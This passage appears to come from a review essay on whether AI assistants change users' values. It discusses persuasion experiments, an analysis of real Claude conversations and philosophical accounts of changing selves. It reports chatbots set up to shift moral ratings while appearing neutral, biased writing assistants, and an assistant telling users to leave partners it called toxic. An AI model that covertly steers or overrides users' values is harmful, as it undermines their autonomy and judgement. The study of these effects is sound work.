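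Most of these studies used a single session with university students, so they are poor evidence about the effects of daily exposure over several years. In an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, a short conversation with a chatbot changed people's value priorities, but the effect had mostly faded by the next task. For the woman with the job offer, the more relevant case would be an assistant that mentioned her career in several hundred conversations. Bardi and Goodwin's theory predicts that such repetition is more likely to have a lasting effect, but none of the 25 experiments tested this prediction.

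### Changing an attitude without changing a value

Research on attitudes has produced better evidence of lasting change. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied doorstep conversations of about ten minutes between canvassers and voters in Miami. Canvassers asked voters to describe a time when someone had judged them for being different, and then to consider whether transgender people might have similar experiences. The control group talked about recycling instead. The researchers measured both groups' attitudes in online surveys that appeared unrelated to the visit. Three months later, voters who had talked about transgender people were still less prejudiced against them than the control group.

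The separate surveys make a demand effect unlikely, and three months is long enough for momentary salience to wear off. Kalla and Broockman (2020) followed this with three larger experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters, some about transgender people and others about immigrants living in the country illegally. In one experiment, arguments alone had no effect. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters and listened without judgment, attitudes changed for at least four months, but only by about 0.08 standard deviations.

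The voters may have become less prejudiced without changing their values. Someone who already believed in treating people kindly could come to see that this belief applies to transgender people too. Broockman and Kalla didn't measure broad values, so this explanation is untested. But it fits how the conversations worked, since canvassers asked voters to draw on their own experience and didn't try to give them a new goal.

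Bardi and Goodwin expect values to resist persuasion more than attitudes do, because values are more central to how people see themselves. The effect Arieli and colleagues found on benevolence (0.43) is about five times the effect Kalla and Broockman found on attitudes (0.08), but the studies differ too much for this to contradict that expectation. Arieli and colleagues studied 58 students, half of whom had completed a half-hour exercise on the same value the researchers later asked about, whereas Kalla and Broockman studied thousands of ordinary voters after a brief talk with a stranger. Small experiments with striking results are also more likely to be published, as Russo and colleagues acknowledge. To find out whether attitudes change more easily, researchers would have to measure both values and attitudes in the same people after the same intervention.

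### People who want to change their own values

Russo and colleagues use "voluntary" value change to mean change that researchers try to bring about on purpose. None of the 25 experiments had participants choose which value they wanted to strengthen and then work on it. Such cases might be rare, according to the review, because people tend to be satisfied with their values, which are close to their idea of who they would like to be, and don't see them as easy to change.

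Some people do want different priorities, however. A man who works every weekend might wish he cared less about promotion and more about his children. The methods in these experiments could in principle help him. He could write down why his family matters to him, or arrange to be reminded every evening, and he would have no reason to resist an influence he had chosen. Whether this would work is unknown. It would also be hard to measure, because someone who hopes to become less ambitious has a strong motive to report that he has. A diary of how he spends his weekends would be better evidence than another questionnaire, although he could stop working weekends and still want the promotion just as much.

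## How conversations with AI change values

Most people who talk to an AI assistant want help with something and aren't trying to change their values. Three experiments from 2026 measured people's values or moral judgements before and after they talked to an AI. In one, the assistants had instructions to stay neutral, and the effect faded within minutes. In the other two, researchers set up chatbots to argue for a particular view, and much of the effect seemed to last two weeks.

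### Assistants that recommend nothing

Rahman and colleagues gave 200 American adults three dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit. One was much like the decision facing the woman with the job offer. Another came from an 18-year-old who wanted to become a personal trainer but whose stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. The third came from a 23-year-old who had signed a lease two hours away, although his family relied on him for rent and to care for a disabled sibling. Participants read one dilemma at a time, wrote the advice they would give, and then answered 19 items from Schwartz's portrait questionnaire.

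Of the 200 participants, 150 discussed their second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before giving advice on it. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text in the same chat window. To measure the effect, the researchers subtracted people's average score on social goals (conservation and self-transcendence) from their average score on personal goals (openness to change and self-enhancement).

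All four groups started out rating social goals higher than personal ones. Compared with the control group, people who talked to ChatGPT then moved 0.43 points towards personal goals, those who talked to Claude 0.38, and those who talked to Gemini 0.31 (d of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). These effects are about as large as those of exercises designed to change a value. But about six minutes later, after a new dilemma without AI, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08. Roughly a third of the shrinkage came from the control group also moving a little towards personal goals, so the people who had talked to an AI didn't go all the way back to where they started.

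The shift came mainly from self-enhancement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group. Centred scores for self-transcendence fell, but mostly because people gave higher ratings overall. Their raw ratings of self-transcendence changed little, so they came to care more about success and status without reporting much less concern for other people.

The cause of the shift is less clear. Rahman and colleagues point out that in earlier tests, commercial models expressed values typical of rich Western countries, which put more weight on individual success. Those values may have caused the shift, but the conversations also took about 3.7 minutes longer than reading the fixed text, and the extra time to think could have had its own effect. The assistants could also bring up new considerations, while the fixed text only restated those already in the post. Every post came from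 someone weighing their own plans against other people's needs, so anyone who spent longer on it may have come to sympathise with the poster. A group that discussed the dilemmas with another person for the same length of time would help separate these explanations.

People's values moved in the same direction, but the researchers found no sign that they converged on one ranking. If everyone in a field walks ten steps north, they are still as far apart as before. The study had 50 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest convergence. The advice people wrote did not become more alike either. Each person's advice shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma, but this borrowing didn't explain whose values shifted.

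A shift that lasts a few minutes can still matter if someone makes a decision in those minutes. The woman with the job offer might accept it right after talking it over with her assistant. An assistant that asks about her values at the end of a conversation and stores the answer could also mistake a temporary shift for a lasting one. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation, or again after a delay.

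### Arguing for rules or for outcomes

For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules that nobody should break, and the other judged actions by how well off they would leave people overall. Participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same 20 with one of the chatbots and judged each again after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they judged them alone once more. The analysis included 124 of the 160 people who started.

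Counting how often people reject a harmful act wouldn't show how they reason, because someone may reject it on principle or because it would do too little good. The researchers therefore used a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so rules and outcomes conflict. Suppose, for example, that breaking a man's arm would save several lives. In the other ten, the harm would achieve too little to be worth it, so both ways of reasoning lead people to reject it. Let U be the probability that a person judges by outcomes, and D the probability that they reject harm on principle when they don't judge by outcomes. Then

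share of harm rejected without a conflict = U + (1 − U) × D

share of harm rejected with a conflict = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second line by 1 − U gives D. For example, someone who rejects the harmful act in nine of the ten dilemmas without a conflict and four of the ten with a conflict has a U of 0.5 and a D of 0.8. The table shows the average standardised scores.

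| Score | Chatbot | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based (D) | Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based (D) | Outcome-based | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based (U) | Outcome-based | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Outcome-based (U) | Rule-based | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |

Each chatbot strengthened its own way of reasoning in participants and had little effect on the other way. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by a d of 0.90 on rule-based scores and 0.98 on outcome-based scores. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. These declines of about two fifths and a quarter are larger than the "only slight decay" Lyu and colleagues describe. The remaining differences are still large for an influence on moral judgement, and the chatbots almost certainly caused them, because the researchers assigned people to the chatbots at random.

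Lyu and colleagues infer that people had internalised the chatbots' principles, but this is hard to establish because the sessions repeated the same dilemmas. Someone who concluded in the second session that it would be wrong to break the man's arm may just have remembered that conclusion in the third. Changing the verdict on a single conflict dilemma moves U by 0.1, so a few remembered verdicts would be enough to keep a score high. The researchers argue that two weeks is long enough to limit the effects of memory, but people who argued about a vivid dilemma may well remember it for longer than that. New dilemmas in the last session would have been a better test.

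Their second experiment did include new topics. It had 274 American participants, some of whom judged the dilemmas without AI. Compared with that group, people who talked to the rule-based chatbot scored higher on rule-based reasoning (d of 0.77) and lower on outcome-based reasoning (−0.75). The outcome-based chatbot raised outcome-based scores by 0.67. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not been set up to discuss, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the use of torture against terrorists.

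According to Lyu and colleagues, the rule-based chatbot made people less willing to vote for all 11 policies by strengthening their rule-based reasoning. For abortion rights, for example, it lowered agreement by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale. The outcome-based chatbot had no reliable effect of this kind on any policy. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people who want to avoid breaking moral rules prefer to leave things as they are, while people who think about outcomes can disagree about what the outcomes will be.

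These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment's random assignment suggests. Each is the chatbot's effect on rule-based scores multiplied by the strength of the link between those scores and views on the policy. The researchers randomised only the chatbot, so that link is a correlation and may not be causal. Religious people, for example, might both reject harm on principle and oppose abortion, which would produce a link even if changing someone's reasoning had no effect on their view of abortion. It is also strange that one moral outlook would lower support for both gun restrictions and torture. Perhaps people who had just spent 20 discussions hearing why a proposed act was wrong were more inclined to reject the next proposal.

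### When the first answer sets the direction

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, to rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change their rating while appearing neutral. For the other four, a different chatbot talked about a harmless topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each act again straight after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the acts once more about two weeks later.

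The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Among the 47 participants who returned two weeks later, ratings that started above 5 fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and 6.8 at the follow-up. Only 26 of them had given any first ratings below 5 in the persuasion condition, and those ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings in the control condition stayed at about 5.5. The paper's abstract says the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the researchers' tests found no reliable difference between the last two ratings.

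Choosing the direction this way can create the appearance of persuasion through regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be closer to the average the next time. Suppose two students both usually rate the teacher's act at 5, but their answers vary by a point. One happens to say 6, so the chatbot argues for leniency, and the other says 4, so it argues for strictness. If both say 5 the next time, each seems to have moved a point in the direction the chatbot argued for, although it persuaded neither of them. In the control condition, the same two changes would cancel out, so an unchanged control average can't rule out this explanation.

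Teng and colleagues reply with a better comparison that splits the control ratings into high and low ones too. Right after the conversations, neither kind had moved reliably, while the ratings in the persuasion condition had. This is decent evidence of an immediate effect, but it isn't conclusive, because people who had talked about pets for five minutes could easily repeat the number they had just given, while people who had discussed the act had a reason to reconsider.

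The reply is less convincing for the two-week result. Between the second rating and the follow-up, high ratings in the control condition also fell, as regression to the mean predicts, while high ratings in the persuasion condition did not fall reliably. The researchers take this as a sign that persuasion lasted. But if the control ratings fell while the persuasion ratings stayed about the same, the gap between them shrank. The researchers tested each interval separately rather than the whole change from the first rating to the last, so it is unclear how much of the gap was left after two weeks. Assigning the chatbot's direction at random would have avoided the problem.

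The effect was also narrow. Participants rated how severely each person deserved to be punished, and the chatbot's overall influence on those ratings was small and had disappeared by the follow-up. The study measured attitudes to eight specific acts, although the paper's title refers to "moral values". Someone could come to judge the teacher less harshly while caring just as much about protecting children.

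### Why one effect faded and the others lasted

| | Rahman and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues, first experiment | Teng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's instructions | Support thinking, recommend nothing | Reason from rules, or from outcomes | Raise or lower the person's rating |
| Measure | Broad value priorities | Verdicts on 20 dilemmas | Ratings of eight acts |
| Last measurement | Minutes later, after a new dilemma | Two weeks later, same dilemmas | Two weeks later, same acts |
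| Effect at that point | None detected | About 60% to 75% of the group difference | Still present, size uncertain |

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so no single difference explains the results. One likely reason is that people remember arguments for a conclusion more easily than a neutral discussion. A person who has heard a good case for leniency towards the teacher can recall it two weeks later and reach the same verdict. A neutral conversation about someone else's job offer may only bring ambition to mind for a while.

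Another difference is that Lyu and Teng brought people back to the cases they had discussed, while Rahman's participants moved on to a new one. The amount of conversation probably mattered too. Lyu and Teng's participants averaged about 49 exchanges with the chatbot, compared with a median of five turns in Rahman's study.

Together, the three experiments make it plausible that an AI can change people's verdicts on the cases it discusses by arguing for a position, and that the change can last at least two weeks. They neither show nor rule out a lasting change in broad values, because nobody has had people talk to a persuasive chatbot and then given them a values questionnaire some weeks later.

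Teng and colleagues suggest that influence from AI may last longer than influence from people, because an earlier study found that conformity to other people's opinions fades within about three days. But they didn't compare their chatbot with a human persuader, and the effects of the doorstep conversations in Miami lasted three months.

### Assistants that finish people's sentences

An AI can also influence people's opinions while helping them write. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. They were twice as likely as people without it to write a paragraph supporting that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

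The largest follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The assistant had more influence than the same suggestions presented as ordinary text. This suggests that people are partly persuaded by their own writing, which would fit the evidence on self-persuasion. But writing can't be the only cause, because Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that attitudes shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions.

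In these experiments, the researchers deliberately biased the assistants and surveyed people right after they finished writing. The results are strong evidence that suggestions can change attitudes, but they don't show whether the change lasts, whether it reaches broad values, or how far a commercial assistant would move people. *Reactive Writers* (2026) argues that assistants can also influence people without deliberate bias, because any writing assistant has to choose which arguments and examples to suggest. Rahman's experiment supports this, since assistants told to stay neutral still moved people in a common direction.

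### Whether people notice

People might be able to protect themselves if they noticed when an AI was influencing them, but their impressions of the AI may not help them notice. Rahman's participants rated the assistant on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness. Together, the ratings explained only 7.5% of the variation in how far people's values shifted, an amount that could easily be due to chance. Teng's participants liked the persuasive chatbot about as much as the one that talked about pets, and found the two equally convincing.

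Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, but the ratings don't establish this, since a person can like a chatbot while knowing that it is trying to change their mind. Asking participants directly whether the chatbot had an agenda would have been a better test. Both studies do suggest that a company can't rely on user satisfaction to detect whether its assistant is changing people's values.

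In the writing experiments, most participants did not realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them, and about three quarters described the suggestions as reasonable and balanced. Some of those people presumably agreed with the assistant from the start, and people tend to see slanted text as balanced when they share its slant. More worryingly, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, and neither warning reduced the effect on their attitudes.

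### Conversations outside the laboratory

Experiments show how an AI can affect people's judgements, but not how often it has the opportunity in ordinary conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had AI models classify the conversations instead of reading them themselves.

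Among other things, the researchers looked for "value judgment distortion potential", where a user hands over moral judgements to the AI, so that its values could override the user's own. In a typical case, someone described a conflict with a partner and asked "am I wrong?", and the assistant called the partner toxic or manipulative and told the user to leave. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. The assistant seldom asked users what they wanted from a relationship.

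Severe cases, in which users systematically left moral judgement to the AI, made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. Milder cases were much more common in conversations about personal decisions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The woman with the job offer would be having the highest-risk kind of conversation.

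The AI's classifications are approximate. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe. An AI that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level unless the human rating was "severe". The figures are probably more useful for comparing topics than for estimating exactly how often the problem occurs.

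The researchers also looked for cases where the potential harm had occurred. They found people who had acted on false beliefs that the AI had confirmed (0.048% of conversations) and people who had acted in ways that didn't reflect their own values (0.018%). Some had sent messages that the AI wrote and then came back to say "it wasn't me". They found no case in which the AI had actually distorted someone's value judgements.

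That is very weak evidence that it never happens. The method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. But someone whose values have changed will usually judge the change by their new values and see nothing to complain about. Similarly, most people who had adopted one of the false beliefs went on believing it and expressed no regret. To detect a change, researchers would have to know what the person valued beforehand, and a single conversation rarely contains that information.

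In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than average. People may like clear answers, and some may have good reasons to defer. Either way, a developer couldn't tell from these ratings that an assistant was replacing its users' judgement with its own.

### No panel of users has measured values

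No study has yet followed AI users for months and measured how their broad values changed. Such a study matters because even a tiny lasting effect could add up. Suppose each conversation shifts someone's priorities by 0.4 points, as in Rahman's experiment, and 1% of that shift remains. If these remaining shifts accumulated, 300 conversations in a year would move the person by 1.2 points, more than the standard deviation in that study. If each instead faded by half every month, the total would level off at about 0.14 points. An experiment with 50 people in each group is too small to detect a remaining shift of 0.004 points, so it can't show whether any of the shift remains after a conversation, or whether what remains fades over time.

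Several studies came close to measuring whether conversations with AI change people's values. Participants in *AI and My Values* (2026) chatted with an AI for weeks and filled in Schwartz's questionnaire, but the aim was to find out whether they thought the AI could work out their values. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) tracked people's impressions of a chatbot over a month of weekly conversations. *From “usefulness” to “dependence”* surveyed Chinese university students four times in 18 months about how useful they found AI, how much they trusted it and whether using it had become a habit. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months and measured their well-being and loneliness.

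The study with the best design is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), which randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with a ChatGPT-like assistant for four weeks. The kind of conversation made no overall difference to people's psychological and social well-being, but those who chose to use the assistant more had worse well-being. As with universities and careers, this may be selection, because people who were already struggling may have used the assistant more. A values questionnaire at the start and end of the trial would have provided the first randomised evidence on whether a month of regular use changes values.

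The Dutch LISS panel could cover longer periods. Its members complete online questionnaires every month and rate their values every year (Smallenbroek et al.), so researchers would only need to add regular questions about AI use. By comparing how the values of 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 other members changed between two waves, they could reliably detect a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations on a given value.* Heavy users would still differ from other people in ways that affect how their values change, so the panel couldn't prove that AI caused any difference. But if their values changed in the same way as everyone else's over several years, that would be good evidence against a large cumulative effect on the average user.

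*This assumes that scores in neighbouring waves correlate at .53, as in the panel's earlier data, and uses a 5% significance level and 80% power.

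## Which of a person's changing values an assistant should serve

Even a perfect record of how someone's values changed wouldn't settle which of those values an assistant should serve. Suppose Daniel, who is 25, asks an assistant to help him plan the next ten years. He wants to become a leading human rights lawyer and accepts that this means long hours, several moves abroad and little time for a family. At 35 he will care most about family. The table gives invented ratings, from 0 to 10, of how good each plan seems to him at each age.

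| Plan | Rating at 25 | Rating at 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Career plan: long hours, moves abroad | 9 | 3 |
| Family plan: a steadier job near home | 5 | 8 |

A developer could give the assistant any of five targets.

| Target | Values that count when he asks at 25 | Values that count when he asks at 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Values at first contact | Those he has at 25 | Those he had at 25 |
| Present values | Those he has at 25 | Those he has at 35 |
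| Values when the outcome arrives | Those he will have at 35 | Those he will have later still |
| Values over a whole life | Those of every age, weighted | Those of every age, weighted |
| Values on reflection | Those he would hold after careful, informed thought | The same |

For most requests, it makes no difference whether an assistant serves a person's past, present or future values. Someone who wants a restaurant for this evening, for example, will have the same values at dinner. The choice affects the assistant's advice when the results are years away, or when the assistant relies on an old record of the person's values.

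### Binding a later self

An assistant that profiles a new user and never updates the profile will keep serving the values that person had when they first used it. When Daniel asks at 35 whether to accept a promotion abroad, it will recommend the promotion because he used to want one. This is usually a mistake. But people sometimes want their present values to bind them later, and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that someone else may then have a duty to hold them to those values.

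Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. Years later he has lost his ideals and asks her to consent.

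Parfit thinks she might well refuse. On his view, a person's identity over time consists mainly in psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character, which can be strong or weak. If they are weak enough, the wife can regard the middle-aged man as a "later self" who cannot release her from a promise she made to the young one, just as nobody can release her from a promise to someone who has died.

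But most people believe that anyone of sound mind can release others from promises made to them. Parfit accepts this, which is why he needs the idea of successive selves. If a smoker has made you promise never to give him cigarettes, you can ignore his later begging because addiction impairs his judgement. The Russian's judgement is unimpaired, so his wife's refusal is justified only if he has in some sense become someone else. Parfit claims only that his view of identity makes this more plausible.

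The politics of the example may also affect readers' judgement. If a young landowner had made his wife promise never to let him give the land away, and had later become a socialist, far fewer readers would want her to keep the promise. This suggests that some of readers' sympathy in Parfit's version is for the peasants rather than the man's earlier self.

Daniel gives his assistant much less reason to hold him to his old values. The Russian called his ideals essential to who he was and asked for a promise, whereas Daniel only asked for a plan. Parfit's argument might support holding users to an explicit request to be bound, but it doesn't support treating an old profile as authoritative.

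### Present values, temptation and ideals

An assistant that serves present values helps Daniel enter the law at 25 and leave it at 35. This respects the person who is asking, and it seems the natural default. But a person's present values can't simply be whatever they want at the moment. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. In Pettigrew's view, Bill still values facing death without religion and is tempted to act against that value. Brenda, another atheist, finds God after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, is fatally injured in a car accident on her way home, and calls for a priest. She has changed, so she should have one. The two cases differ much as fluctuation differs from durable change, but an assistant at the bedside would hear the same request from both.

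Serving a person's present values is harder to defend when the results of a choice are distant. Erik, another of Pettigrew's characters, can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month in return for a trip to a theme park with terrifying rides when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't then. An assistant that served only his present taste for thrills would waste his money. A defender of present values can reply that Erik presumably also cares now about enjoying himself at ninety.

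That reply works for tastes but not for ideals. As Bykvist (2007) points out in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, someone who wants to be honest in later life wants this even if they no longer care about honesty by then. So the assistant would need to know why Daniel wants his career. If he wants it because he expects to enjoy it, then evidence that he will stop enjoying it counts against the plan by his present values. If he believes that he ought to defend people against their governments no matter how he later feels about it, the same evidence counts for much less.

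### Judging a life by the person who leads it

Perhaps Daniel's values at 35 should decide, since he will have to live with the plan then. By those values, the family plan wins 8 to 3. But this assumes that he will have the same values at 35 whatever he does, and a career in law might keep him ambitious.

| Daniel at 35 | Rating of the career life | Rating of the family life |
|---|---|---|
| If he followed the career plan | 7 | 4 |
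| If he followed the family plan | 3 | 8 |

A person's future values can depend on what they choose now, in which case there is no such thing as "their values at 35" until they choose. Bykvist describes a philosopher who must choose between a post at Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who would come to prefer whichever life they chose. The reverse can happen too. In *Prudence for changing selves* (2006), Bykvist considers someone who will wish they were single if they marry, and wish they were married if they don't.

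Bykvist's answer is to compare how strongly the person would favour each life while leading it, ignoring how they would judge it while leading the other. For Daniel this means comparing the 7 with the 8, so the family plan wins narrowly. An example from Pettigrew makes the rule easier to accept. One pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, while another makes you hate both, but the ice cream slightly less. You can have the first pill with sorbet or the second with ice cream. The first option is obviously better, even though you would prefer ice cream after either pill.

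The rule favours lives that make people easy to please. If some job would turn Daniel into a person who rated dull routine at 10, the rule would recommend that job over both plans, however much he would despise it now. An assistant following the rule would also have a reason to steer users towards whatever values are easiest to satisfy. Bykvist reduces this problem by counting only attitudes that are rational, autonomous and authentic. Bykvist also assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same within each possible life, to set aside conflicts between earlier and later attitudes. The theory is therefore better suited to choosing between possible futures than to settling a disagreement between Daniel at 25 and Daniel at 35.

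### Weighing past, present and future

Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes a prudent life as one in which a person always acted so as to coordinate and satisfy their past, present and future desires as well as possible. Pettigrew turns a similar idea into a formula by treating a person as a group whose members are that person's selves at different times:

value of a plan = sum over all selves of (weight of that self × its rating of the life the plan leads to)

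The weights add up to 1. If the future is uncertain, the person works out this sum for each possible future and averages the results according to how likely they now think each future is. In the first table, let *w* be the weight of Daniel at 35 and 1 − *w* the weight of Daniel at 25. The career plan is then worth 9 − 6*w* and the family plan 5 + 3*w*, so the family plan is better if *w* is above 4/9.

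One problem with giving every year of life the same weight is that a person's future values can outweigh their present ones. If Daniel's priorities change at 33 and he lives to 85, he will put family first for 52 of his 60 remaining years. Pettigrew has a different objection to equal weights. Suppose someone can either work to make an oppressive society somewhat better or learn to like it as it is. Equal weights imply that they should learn to like it if that would make them contented enough, and Pettigrew calls such conclusions monstrous in some cases.

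Pettigrew therefore gives more weight to selves whose values are close to the person's present ones. Past selves can also earn some weight by making sacrifices that benefit the person now. Daniel, who is 35 and spent his twenties studying, might owe some weight to the values he held then, but he wouldn't have to follow them.

An assistant that weighted Daniel's past and future selves by closeness would change its advice when he changed his mind, much as if it served only his present values. At 25 he gives his later self less say because that self disagrees with him, and at 35 he discounts his younger self for the same reason. This is awkward, but Pettigrew sees some of it as a merit. Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that he will later want to keep the money for his children, and Pettigrew thinks Fernando shouldn't give way just because his later self will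 feel strongly about it.

Averaging also works only if a 9 at 25 means the same as a 9 at 35, and people may come to use the scale differently, as they do with value questionnaires. Pettigrew also gets one piece of evidence wrong. To show that people grow into their jobs, the book cites research by Bardi and colleagues and concludes that police training makes recruits value conformity more, but the research found no such change. The philosophical problem doesn't depend on this example, but Daniel shouldn't assume that any job he takes will change him to fit it.

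### Choices that change the chooser

All these calculations assume that Daniel can estimate his later ratings. L. A. Paul (2014) argues in *Becoming a Vampire* that for some of the most important choices he can't, at least not in the way he would like to. In her example, you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say they love it, but that you have to be a vampire to know what it is like. You can't compare the two lives by imagining them, because you can't imagine life as a vampire. Your friends' enthusiasm is also hard to use as a guide, since they now have the preferences of vampires.

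Paul thinks that having a first child is like this. The experience teaches parents something they couldn't have learned any other way, and it may change what they care about. Paul accepts that Daniel could rely on statistics about how other people respond to parenthood, but finds this unsatisfying because it leaves Daniel's own perspective out of a decision about his own life. Paul thinks it would be better for Daniel to decide whether he wants to find out who he would become.

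Pettigrew's formula treats future values as one more uncertain fact. If seven in ten people like Daniel come to rate family life at 8 and the others at 2, its expected rating is 6.2. Such figures are evidence about Daniel even if he can't picture that life, so Paul's argument doesn't make them worthless. But the argument gives an assistant good reason to present them as facts about other people and not as knowledge of what he will want.

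### Values on reflection

Perhaps the assistant should serve the values Daniel would hold if he knew all the relevant facts and thought them through. This would at least correct his mistakes. If he wrongly believes that human rights lawyers rarely work weekends, he would presumably want to know before he commits himself. But reflection can settle the conflict between his younger and older selves only if both would arrive at the same values, and Bykvist sees little reason to expect that. Well-informed people's desires still depend on their character, and people with opposed ideals can agree on every fact. One could instead define reflective values as those of someone who cares only about what is objectively worthwhile, but then Daniel's own desires play no part.

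The main objection is that the same person, starting from the same values, may end up with different ones depending on the order in which they consider things. Suppose Daniel gives family 40% of the weight in his decisions and career 60%. He has two long conversations, one with a father who regrets missing his children's early years and would give family 100%, and one with a lawyer who is glad she gave everything to her cases and would give family 0%. Each conversation moves Daniel halfway to the speaker's position. He ends up giving family 35% if he talks to the father first and 60% if he talks to the lawyer first.

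| Order | Weight on family at the start | After the first conversation | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father, then lawyer | 40% | 70% | 35% |
| Lawyer, then father | 40% | 20% | 60% |

He hears the same things in both cases, but he ends up putting career first in one and family first in the other. More reflection of the same kind wouldn't help. If he kept talking to the lawyer and the father in turn, the weight he gives family would swing forever between about 33% after the lawyer and 67% after the father.

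Few people are quite this impressionable, and someone who noticed the pattern could try to weigh both conversations together, though careful people could disagree about how. The worry has some experimental support, since the students in Maio and Olson's experiments changed their ratings of their values just by listing their reasons for them. An assistant that guides someone's reflection also has to bring up one consideration before another.

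Reflection can still be useful. If Daniel reaches the same conclusion after thinking it through in several different ways, the assistant has good reason to treat that conclusion as his considered view. If his conclusions differ, there may be no fact about what he would value on reflection, and the developer will need to choose something else for the assistant to serve in that decision.

### Moral choices that change within days

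Whichever target a developer picks, the evidence is often a snapshot, a record of someone's values or preferences taken at one time and used later. A snapshot can mislead because the person answered on an unusual day or has changed since. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how well snapshots of moral choices hold up over a week or two in *Moral Change or Noise?*

Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and years of life they stood to gain. Each of the five sessions had 60 such pairs, and sessions were about two days apart on average. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order each time so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers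 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. More than 800 others passed the attention checks but completed too few sessions, so the sample probably consists of unusually diligent people.

On average, people departed from their own most common answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time. The 20% is more than half the rate expected from someone who tossed a coin each time, which is only 34% to 38% over six to ten attempts because whichever answer came up more often would count as the most common one. Departures were more frequent when the pair involved harder trade-offs and among people who took more features into account.

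To find out whether people had changed how they decided, the researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, estimating how much weight the person gave each feature. They then divided people at the median on both the stability of their answers and the stability of their models.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | What happened over time |
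|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on fewer features, but started with more |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Changed the weights they gave to features |

The last row is weaker evidence of real change than it seems. With only 60 choices per session, inconsistent answers will make the estimated weights change even if the person's priorities stay the same. Keswani and colleagues report that the total shift in these people's weights rose steeply across sessions, but the measure adds each new shift to the previous ones, so it can never fall. Two models of the same person also agreed less when the sessions were further apart. This is better evidence of change, because noise alone shouldn't grow with time, but the correlation was small (−0.12).

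Instability made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a neural network on each person's own choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For a language model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points, although that model made more errors in every group. Much of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict someone who answers the same question differently on the same day. But for the least stable group, networks trained on the first, third or fourth session also made more errors the further ahead they had to predict, and their accuracy fell within about a week.

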